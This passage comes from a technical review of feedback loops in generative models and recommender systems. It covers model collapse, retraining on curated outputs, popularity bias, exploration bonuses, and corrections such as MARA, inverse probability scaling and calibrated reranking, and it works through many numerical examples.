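Model outputs reach later training most slowly through the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central sites.

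The AI share of the next model's training text may not be a quarter, because that figure includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, and developers don't use all pages equally. The web still supplies far more human writing than the other three routes do. But the human share is shrinking, and people who write with a model's help tend to produce more similar texts.

### Replacing data and adding to it

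*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known warning about this loop. It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of a model trains on its predecessor's output and gradually represents the original data less accurately. Rare content disappears in early collapse, and by late collapse the model has settled on a distribution that is little like the original and often has much less variety.

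When each model trains only on the previous model's outputs, chance alone is enough to reduce diversity, even without raters or rewards. Suppose one text in 1,000 expresses an unusual view, and each generation trains on 1,000 texts sampled from the one before. The chance that a sample contains no example of the view is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A model that copies that sample's proportions exactly will never express the view, and neither will its successors. The remaining views also become more or less common by chance, and after enough generations only one is left. Models that can't represent the data exactly, or that learn it imperfectly, introduce further errors.

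Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every 64-token passage, and trained the next generation on the continuations. When they kept none of the original articles, later generations became worse at predicting real text. When they mixed in a random 10% of the originals each time, the decline was minor. Later generations lost variety, writing more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also introduced errors, writing some text that the first model would never have produced.

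Shumailov and colleagues may have made the result worse by generating text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling from all possible continuations. This removes unusual text in every generation, even if the model has learned to write it.

In the harsher version of this experiment, new data replaced the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) instead added each generation's output to the original data and all earlier outputs, and found that collapse no longer occurred. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the mathematics for models that fit a bell curve to their data. If every generation replaces the last, the variance shrinks to zero. If the data accumulate, with $n$ new samples per generation, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

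$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 samples per generation, this fraction is 98%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even with accumulation, the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data.

New text on the web tends to add to older text rather than replace it, because old pages can stay online and developers can keep earlier copies. Model collapse in its original form is therefore unlikely in language models. But these results assume that the synthetic data are a random sample of the model's outputs, whereas people usually choose which outputs to keep.

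### Retraining on outputs that people selected

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and later models can train on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model repeatedly trains on outputs chosen this way.

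In their theory, the model produces $K$ samples and a user picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sample's reward. For $K = 2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. The next model learns to imitate the chosen samples and never sees the rejected ones. When $K$ is very large, one round changes the probability of an output $y$ from $p_t(y)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_t(y')\, e^{r(y')}}.$$

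Each round of choosing and copying multiplies the probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales, so $t$ rounds multiply it by $e^{tr}$. The optimum of RLHF multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$. Ten rounds therefore have the same result as RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, without a fitted reward model or reinforcement learning.

A small example shows how fast this narrows a model's output. A model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of users prefer A. Each user sees two samples. If the model currently gives A with probability $p$, both samples are A with probability $p^2$, and the user sees one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$. The share of A among the chosen answers is then

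$$p^2 + 0.6 \times 2p(1-p) = 1.2p - 0.2p^2.$$

The first round gives 55%. The next model writes A 55% of the time, and the second round gives 60%. The table continues the calculation and compares it with two variations. In one, users choose from a very large number of samples. In the other, half of every training set consists of the original data, in which A and B are equally common.

| Round | Two samples | Very many samples | Two samples, half original data |
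|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 54% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 98% | 55% |

After ten rounds with two samples, the effective number of answers falls from 2 to 1.2. If half of the training data is original, it stays at 1.98 however long the process continues. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move from the original data, provided that selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of each training set. For a choice among four pictures, that means less than a quarter. This condition is stricter than necessary in the example above, which remains stable when selected outputs make up exactly half.

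They also tested the theory on small photographs in ten categories. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 that simulated users had chosen. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model eventually produced only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any category, the mix of categories still grew more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the categories roughly balanced, while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

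Qiao and colleagues are more pessimistic about selection. They prove that if people always keep the outputs closest to one ideal, variance shrinks to zero even when all earlier data stay in the training set. Their result probably differs from that of Ferbach and colleagues because the latter hold the share of original data constant. If data accumulate in equal batches, the original data make up half of the training set after one round but only 9% after ten. Developers would then have to add unselected human data or give the original data more weight, in addition to keeping old data. However, the decline in variance slows over time when data accumulate, and a single ideal is a poor model of requests that have several kinds of good answer.

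### Evidence for lock-in

The lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues adds people's beliefs to the loop. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. The system learns from everyone's current estimate and reports back a combined one. People treat this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. If $N-1$ people each give the system's estimate a weight of $\lambda_2$, and the system gives each of theirs a weight of $\lambda_1$, the group becomes certain of a false value whenever

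$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But people may trust a source less if it combines more opinions, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for large groups.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, which started with different opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy summarized everyone's views, and the simulated people consulted it as an expert and updated their own. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulation shows that the loop can produce lock-in, but the simulated people were all the same model, were told how much to trust the expert, and received no new evidence from outside.

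To look for the effect in real use, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website offering free access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted concepts from users' messages and measured how closely related those concepts were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

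Their main evidence comes from three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions had learned from recent users and reinforced their ideas, the trend in diversity should turn downward at each switch. The trend in the main measure turned downward at all three. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, only two of six measures showed a significant downward turn. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for each user's identity and other differences. All six measures fell after the updates, but only two fell significantly. The fall in the main measure was not significant ($p = 0.07$).

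These results are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one. Slow trends are unlikely to explain a sudden change at a version switch, but a new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from users. It might be better at certain tasks and so attract different requests. The evidence also covers only three dates, and Qiu and colleagues call it "early-stage". A stronger test would randomly assign people to models that had or had not trained on recent conversations.

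Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that newer language models mostly gave broader answers than older ones. One would expect narrower answers if feedback were already the main influence on these models. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on 155 topics such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. For each topic they used 200 differently worded requests, split the responses into individual claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of claims from the Shannon entropy, after adjusting for how completely each sample covered what the model might say.

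The number of effective claims per topic rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 2,621, but up to 40 pages from a plain Google search contained at least 3,110, or 18.7% more. Giving models retrieved web pages raised their number of effective claims by about 70% on average, but this advantage could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate those pages.

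The study doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because better training or broader data could have outweighed its effect. It also counts false claims as variety, and it measures answers to many requests rather than repeated answers to the same one. Newer models can therefore make more varied claims about the Berlin Wall and still give more predictable one-word answers, as many did in Parikh's census.

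### Language models inside recommenders

Some shops and streaming services now use language models to make recommendations, so a language model can be directly part of the faster loop. *SPRec* (2024) tested how two kinds of training, SFT and DPO, affect such a model before any feedback. It divided 100 films or books into five groups by popularity and trained a model to recommend them without any information about the user. SFT biased the model slightly towards one group. DPO, with randomly chosen items as the rejected answers, made the model recommend almost only the most popular items.

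The formula for the optimum suggests why this concentration occurs. If winners appear in the training data in proportion to their popularity and losers appear at random, an item twice as popular as another wins two thirds of the comparisons between them. With $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum would multiply its odds relative to the other item by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. *SPRec* reduced the concentration by using the model's own recommendations as the losers, so feeding outputs back into training can also counteract a bias.

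*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated the full feedback loop with data on films, books and local businesses. It used language models in three ways: to invent interactions for items that had none, to write profiles of users and items, and to make recommendations directly. In each of five periods, the simulated users consumed whatever the system recommended, and the system retrained on the result.

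At first, invented interactions and written profiles led to recommendations of more popular items than people had actually chosen. The direct recommender did not do this, possibly because between 4% and 13% of its suggestions were items that didn't exist. Over the five periods, however, recommendations kept shifting toward more popular items. The effects were weaker when half of the new data came from people's real choices, and on films the direct recommender then became more accurate over time instead of less. This agrees with Ferbach and colleagues' result that original data stabilize the loop.

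Generative recommenders, a newer kind of system, assign each item a short sequence of codes, from broad to specific, and recommend an item by generating its codes. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, TIGER and OneRec, with two conventional systems. Language models simulated about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys, and each system was retrained 15 times on the simulated shoppers' choices.

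| After 15 rounds | Overlap between users' lists, office products | Overlap between users' lists, toys | Gini coefficient of exposure, toys (first round to last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90 to 0.92 |

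Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally make users less alike. Their results clearly support this for office products, but on toys OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four systems. Exposure became more concentrated under every system, and on toys it was already highly concentrated under the generative ones after the first round.

On office products, the ten most common first codes, which stand for broad groups of items, rose from 27% to 87% of TIGER's recommendations. The most specific codes stayed much more varied, so users still saw different products, but from fewer parts of the catalogue. Yang and colleagues trained OneRec with SFT only, so the experiment did not test whether the concentration that *SPRec* found under DPO would grow with each retraining.

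## Exploration and corrections for popularity

A recommender that retrains on responses to its own recommendations can stay wrong about an item for years, because once it stops showing the item, it gets no new data to correct the score. Researchers use two main remedies. Exploration shows some items whose appeal is uncertain, to find out how much people like them. Weighting corrects the existing data for items' unequal exposure.

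### Showing uncertain items to learn their worth

Statisticians call the choice between proven and uncertain options a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to play. One standard rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each item the score

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the share of item $i$'s showings that led to a play, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has shown item $i$, and $t$ is the total number of showings across all items. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the item gets more showings.

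Suppose a home page has one place for a new song. Song A has had 900 showings, and 30% of them led to a play. Song B has had 20 showings, with a play rate of 25%. Ranking by play rate would show A to everyone from now on. The bandit rule gives A a score of 0.42 and B a score of 1.08, so the next visitor sees B. If B's rate stays at 25%, its score falls below A's after about 460 showings, and the service has lost about 22 plays by exploring. If listeners turn out to like B more than A, the service has found a hit it would otherwise have missed.

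An ordinary experiment on users can easily miss the benefit of exploration. Users in the treatment group are shown songs they may not like, but their responses go into a shared log that improves recommendations for everyone, including the control group. To measure the benefit, a platform has to split its catalogue as well as its users, so that one group's data never affect the other's recommendations, and then wait for new items to gain an audience.

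Exploration can also help users by introducing them to unfamiliar subjects they turn out to enjoy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested this on a Google platform with billions of users. They built two modified versions of a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. One added an entropy bonus, which rewards the system for spreading its recommendations over more items. The other multiplied the reward when a user enjoyed an item on a topic absent from their recent history.

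The table shows results on recorded data. Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that belong to different topics. The last column is the share of recommended items that the user enjoyed and that came from a topic new to them.

| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Enjoyed and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
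| Extra reward for new topics | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

The two changes raised topic diversity equally, but they had different effects on live users. The entropy bonus did not significantly improve users' enjoyment, and at the strength in the table it made the live results slightly worse. The extra reward for new topics increased enjoyment and the number of days people returned. Users in that group also engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap widened over the six-week experiment.

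The successful version increased individual diversity, but its recommendations were about as popular as the original system's, so it did not help long-tail items. The entropy bonus shifted recommendations towards less popular items but did not benefit users. This suggests that exploration is more valuable when the reward for an unusual recommendation depends on whether users like it.

### Correcting the log

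Inverse propensity weighting takes the log as it is and counts each play in inverse proportion to the chance that the user saw the item:

$$\text{corrected plays of } i = \sum_{\text{plays of } i} \frac{1}{P(i \text{ shown})}.$$

Suppose 1,000 people visit a page that shows song A with a probability of 90% and song B with a probability of 10%. Listeners like the songs equally and play each one 30% of the time they see it. The log will contain about 270 plays of A and 30 of B. Dividing each count by the probability that the song was shown, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, gives about 300 for both, so the correction removes A's advantage.

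The drawback is high variance. Each play of B counts ten times, so random variation in the number of plays is also multiplied by ten. The typical error in the corrected count is about 16 plays for A and 54 for B. If the page showed B with a probability of only 1%, the log would contain about three plays, each counting 100 times, and the typical error would be about 170. If the page never shows a song, the log has no plays of it to weight. A strict top-$k$ list never shows most of the catalogue, so weighting works only if the system has done some exploring.

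Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, extend the method to systems that retrain repeatedly. They observe that earlier data affect the next recommendations only through the system's predictions. Breaking the loop therefore requires estimating how a user would rate an item if the system recommended it regardless of those predictions. A platform can calculate the weights for this estimate from its own model, which determines the probability of each recommendation.

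Many recommenders never suggest the same item to a user twice, so the probability of recommending it again is zero and the usual inverse-probability weight is infinite. Krauth and colleagues' method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), handles these cases by using data from other rounds. This assumes that a user's response to an item stays the same over time. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the mean squared error of predicted ratings was 2.00 without a correction, 1.99 with weights based on popularity alone and 1.82 with CAFL.

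CAFL had mixed effects on diversity. It reduced the overlap between users' recommendations in a simulation based on film ratings, but increased it in one that used Chaney and colleagues' simulated users. In the second simulation, a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items, and so had no feedback loop, also produced more overlap than the uncorrected one. Chaney and colleagues had found that repeated training made users more alike than a single training did, but repeated training also gave the recommender more data. By comparing the feedback loop with random data, Krauth and colleagues show that feedback can make users less alike.

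Correcting for popularity only makes the scores more accurate, and a top-$k$ list still leaves out every item below the cutoff.

Evidence about the lasting effects of corrections is scarce. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction through repeated retraining or on live users. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as click rates. The review also cites simulations in which corrections that worked at first failed after many rounds.

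### Exploration in preference optimization

Preference data have a similar gap, because raters seldom compare answers that the model rarely gives. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds a bonus to DPO that encourages the model to write responses the existing comparisons don't cover, so that raters can judge them. *Outcome-Based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) adds a similar bonus on problems with checkable answers, for final answers that the model has rarely reached.

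Exploration bonuses help if the model has overlooked a better answer. For example, if raters would prefer an unusual wedding poem but have never seen one, exploration can show them one, and training will then make such poems more common. But once the rewards are accurate, more exploration can't restore variety if the model maximizes its objective by favoring a few answers.

Many exploration bonuses shrink with the square root of the number of times an answer has occurred, for example $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose two answers are equally good, the reference model favours one by 15 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After 1,500 occurrences of the common answer and 100 of the rare one, the bonuses are 0.026 and 0.1, and the optimal odds fall to about 7 to 1. After 150,000 and 10,000 occurrences, the bonuses have nearly vanished and the optimal odds are back at about 14 to 1. Exploration has by then shown that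 the two answers are equally good, but a model that optimizes the objective still writes the rare one about as seldom as the reference model does.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows the same limit in a small experiment. An agent moved through a grid to one of two endpoints, A or B, which earned equal rewards. There were 35 routes to A and 7 to B. The agent trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. It also received an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. It found both endpoints early in training, but by the end it went to A almost every time.

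To explain this, Sinha and colleagues analyse how the odds between two outcomes change during training. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The right-hand side is $0.18 - 0.06 = 0.12$. Because this is positive, the more common answer pulls further ahead, even though the two are equally good.

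Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is too strong for ordinary post-training because their equation describes training on reward alone. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives equally rewarded answers the same relative odds as the reference model does. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero. But a weak penalty does little to restore the reference odds, which may be why nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' models ended up writing only "1" or only "2".

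### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the optimum by giving good answers a bonus for being rare. It needs a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as good, and an anchor $z$, which is the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. The new reward is

$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau, \\[4pt] r(z) + \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } r(y) \geq \tau. \end{cases}$$

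In the earlier example, two equally good answers have reference odds of 15 to 1. The usual objective leaves those odds unchanged, with an effective number of 1.13. With $\beta = 0.1$, MARA adds $0.1 \times \log 15$, or about 0.27, to the rarer answer's reward. At the optimum, this multiplies the rarer answer's odds by $e^{(0.1 \log 15)/0.1} = 15$, so the two answers become equally likely and the effective number rises to 2. Answers below the threshold get no bonus, however rare they are.

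The method does not distinguish among answers above the threshold, so a brilliant story becomes no more likely than one that barely passes. A higher threshold protects quality but spreads the probability over fewer answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the task of writing "1" or "2". Many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and were as accurate as runs with ordinary training. In the experiment on chat requests, the threshold was a high percentile of the rewards in each batch. The table compares MARA with whichever of the two standard algorithms scored better. The second reward comes from a separate reward model that was not used in training.

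| Version | Training reward | Separate reward | Distinct answers per prompt | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| Standard algorithm | 15.6 | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

The forward KL version gave about 0.7 more distinct answers than the standard algorithm, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. The reverse KL version's gain was well within the margin of error. Neither version restored the embedding diversity that training had removed. MARA helped somewhat on chat requests without a clear loss of quality, but much less than on the task with only two correct answers.

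### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, looks more like the correction for clicks. It replaces the reward $r(o)$ of an outcome with

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{p(o)},$$

where $p(o)$ is the current model's probability of producing that outcome. The calculation of each update treats $p(o)$ as a fixed number. In effect, training then maximizes $\sum_o r(o) \log p(o)$, and this sum is largest when each probability is proportional to the reward. Two answers with rewards of 1 each get half of the probability, and answers with rewards of 1 and 0.5 get two thirds and one third.

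In practice, the algorithm estimates $p(o)$ by counting. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, giving the correct answer A 12 times, another correct answer B twice, and wrong answers twice. Each A receives a reward of $1/0.75$, or 1.33, and each B receives $1/0.125$, or 8. The rewards for A and B each total 16, so A loses the advantage it had from being common.

Inverse propensity weighting and inverse probability scaling have similar formulas, since both divide by a probability, but they serve different purposes. Inverse propensity weighting improves a recommender's estimate of what people like from its click log, and the recommender then ranks the items as before. Inverse probability scaling changes how the model distributes its answers, not its estimate of their quality, so it could preserve variety even where a recommender with perfect scores would show everyone the same song.

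Sinha and colleagues applied the method to language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions. In its three kinds of puzzle, a model must propose causal networks that fit some data, three-dimensional structures that match a view from above, or logical rules that fit observed traits. Each puzzle has a complete list of solutions, so the researchers could measure the share that a trained model found. FlowRL is another method designed to match probabilities to rewards.

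| Method | Causes and effects | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| FlowRL | 13% | 27% | 11% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 44% | 90% | 61% |

These are large gains, and extra sampling would not have let the other methods catch up, because they soon stopped finding new solutions. However, the result depends on the settings. On the causal puzzles, Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and a lower limit on the estimated probability. The share of solutions found ranged from 18% to 44%, and the table shows the best result. Small groups give crude estimates of probability, while large groups can contain very rare outcomes whose huge weights make training unstable. Weighted clicks have the same variance problem, and the lower limit is a common compromise that reduces the variance but adds some bias.

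Both teams also tested their methods on models that write the structures of possible drug molecules as text. Their reward functions had the same names and combined how strongly a molecule binds to its target with how easily chemists could make it. On the SYNTH task, MARA found 6,834 different molecules with rewards above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. Inverse probability scaling found 7,371, compared with 5,695.

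On the second task, ALL-AMIDE, MARA found 5,635 molecules and its baseline found 5,433. Sinha and colleagues report 1,478 for their method and one for the baseline. Their limit of 5,000 evaluations can't explain the baseline's poor result, because GX-Chen and colleagues' version of it needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 molecules. The setups may have differed in other ways, but Sinha and colleagues' comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of inverse probability scaling. MARA's gains were small, and it found no more structurally different groups of molecules than its baseline.

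### Why rare text needs a test of quality

A recommender can explore fairly safely because somebody made every item in its catalogue and thought it worth offering. Chen and colleagues' system chose from only the 10 million most popular items of the previous 48 hours. Nobody has filtered a language model's possible outputs in this way. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and nearly all are nonsense.

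The threshold in MARA matters for this reason. If every response received the bonus for rarity, the bonus would exactly cancel the reference model's part of the KL penalty, leaving the reward plus an entropy bonus. At the optimum, each response's probability would then be proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a nonsensical response with a reward five points below a good one would be about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely. But nonsensical responses outnumber good ones by far more than that, so together they would have nearly all the probability. If training reached this optimum, an entropy bonus that only failed to please a recommender's users could make a language model useless.

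Entropy bonuses can't fully prevent concentration either. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a weak bonus lets training magnify small differences in reward, as a weak KL penalty does.

Inverse probability scaling has no built-in threshold. It works well if wrong answers get a reward of exactly zero, as they can in a puzzle. But suppose a request has ten excellent responses with a reward of 1 each and a thousand mediocre ones with a reward of 0.1 each. The mediocre responses have a total reward of 100 and the excellent ones a total of 10, so the model would write a mediocre response 91% of the time.

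Raters' preferences also don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of its predictions. But under inverse probability scaling, rewards of 1 and 2 give shares of 33% and 67%, while rewards of 11 and 12 give 48% and 52%. Developers would have to choose a zero point before using the method with an ordinary reward model, and their choice would affect how varied the answers became. The method also doesn't work directly with reinforcement learning algorithms that use a learned estimate of value, such as PPO, which many developers have used for RLHF.

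Repeat sales of a kettle are easy to count, but it is harder to tell when a model has repeated an answer. If 16 stories in a group all differ by at least a word, each has a frequency of 1/16. Inverse probability scaling then multiplies every reward by 16 and corrects nothing, even if all the stories are about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. To use the method on stories, developers would first have to group them by meaning, as some diversity rewards do.

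MARA avoids counting by using the reference model's probability of the whole text. But at its optimum, every text above the threshold is equally likely, so an idea that the model can express acceptably in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the share of an idea with one acceptable wording. Longer texts also have lower probabilities, which increases their reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, twenty extra tokens with an average probability of one half would add about 1.4 points. Unless the reward model penalizes unnecessary length, MARA could therefore encourage long answers as well as unusual ones.

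MARA and inverse probability scaling still need exploration, because they can only change the rewards of responses that the model writes during training. If a good answer never appears in a batch, MARA can't give it a bonus and inverse probability scaling can't give it a weight. Recommender systems have the same limit, since no correction can recover the plays of a song that nobody saw.

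## Calibration to a target distribution

Calibration is meant to reproduce the proportions of a target mix, whereas MARA is meant to make all acceptable answers equally likely, however many people want each one. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a paper from Netflix, Steck (2018) gives the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A calibrated list of ten recommendations would contain seven romances and three action films.

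A recommender optimized only for accuracy won't produce that list. If it has only the viewer's genre shares, always guessing romance is right 70% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the shares is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Information about individual films doesn't necessarily help. In MovieLens data, the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. But this viewer chooses romance 2.33 times as often as action, so the tenth romance is still more likely to be played than the top action film, and all ten recommendations are romances.

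### Reranking a list

Steck's method leaves the recommender's scores alone and changes how the system builds the list. It looks for the list $I$ that maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i \in I} s(i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_g p(g)\log\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}.$$

Here $s(i)$ is the score of film $i$, $p(g)$ is the share of genre $g$ in the viewer's history, and $q(g)$ is its share in the list. The second sum is the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the divergence is infinite if a genre from the history is missing from the list, the method blends 1% of $p$ into $q$.

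Checking every possible list would take too long, so a greedy algorithm adds one film at a time, always choosing the film that gives the list so far the highest value. Suppose all films have the same score, so only the mix matters. The algorithm picks a romance first, because a list of one romance is closer to 70/30 than a list of one action film. It picks an action film second, because one of each is closer than two romances. If it continues this way, action films take second, fifth and ninth place, and the finished list has the right proportions. The viewer also gets a reasonable mix without scrolling to the end. The greedy list isn't always the best, and *ExCalibR* (2023) reports better trade-offs between calibration and relevance from an exact optimization.

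Steck tested the method on about 10 million MovieLens records. Recall measures how many of a viewer's held-out plays the list contains, and mismatch is the average KL divergence.

| λ | Recall, 10 films | Mismatch, 10 films | Recall, 50 films | Mismatch, 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.084 | 0.460 | 0.061 |
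| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

On a list of ten, moderate calibration removes 60% of the mismatch with the target distribution and lowers recall by 5%, but near-complete calibration lowers recall by more than half. Longer lists lose much less recall because they have room for minor interests.

A calibrated list can lack diversity. Someone who has watched only romances gets only romances. For the original viewer, the most varied list would be half action, which doesn't match their history. Steck therefore suggests blending some of every genre into the target, so that viewers can discover interests their history doesn't show.

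### A test on Norwegian television

In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) tried calibrating popularity, instead of genre, on the streaming service of the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. Their method divides films into a popular head, a middle and a tail, and reranks each user's list so that its mix of the three is closer to the mix in the user's history. Half of the active users got reranked lists.

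The usual settings from offline research had little effect. With the head defined as the most popular 20% of films, nearly everyone was classed as preferring popular films, and fewer than 30% of the test group got a different list. The changes were also mostly near the end of the ten-film list, which few people scrolled to. The researchers therefore reranked only the first five films and tried narrower definitions of the head.

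| Version | Change in click-through rate | Different films shown (control, test) | Different films watched (control, test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head is the top 5% | +1.25% | 3,038, 2,682 | 2,545, 2,884 |
| Head is the top 2.5% | −4.18% | 2,860, 2,242 | 2,540, 2,954 |
| Random replacements | +2.25% | 2,625, 2,542 | 2,492, 2,960 |

The first two changes in clicks were only marginally significant ($p$ of 0.06 and 0.05). The third version inserted less popular films at random, regardless of the user's tastes, and did at least as well as the first. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that people may have been curious about films they hadn't seen before. If so, the small gain in clicks is not evidence that matching each user's history works.

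The test groups watched a wider range of films, although their recommendations covered a narrower range. They watched more distinct films than the recommendations contained, so some of this viewing must have started elsewhere on the service. The number of distinct films a group watches also depends on the group's size, and TV 2 did not allow the exact sizes to be published.

In an online study with 500 users, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) found that calibration shifted people's choices without making the recommendations seem worse, but they also had trouble finding suitable parameters. There is even less evidence about repeated retraining. Stoecker and colleagues found 24 studies that used live tests or several rounds of training, and only three of them adjusted a recommender's output after scoring, as calibration does.

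### Splitting the KL penalty

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer one of two answers, and the reference model gives both the same probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the usual optimum turns odds of 7 to 3 into $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. The majority's answer then makes up 99.98% of responses, and the minority's answer almost disappears, much as action films do from the accurate list.

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the remedy from Slocum and colleagues, starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It can be written as

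$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ rewards variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ penalizes responses that the reference model finds unlikely. In the usual objective, one number controls both. SPL gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$, which changes the optimal odds to

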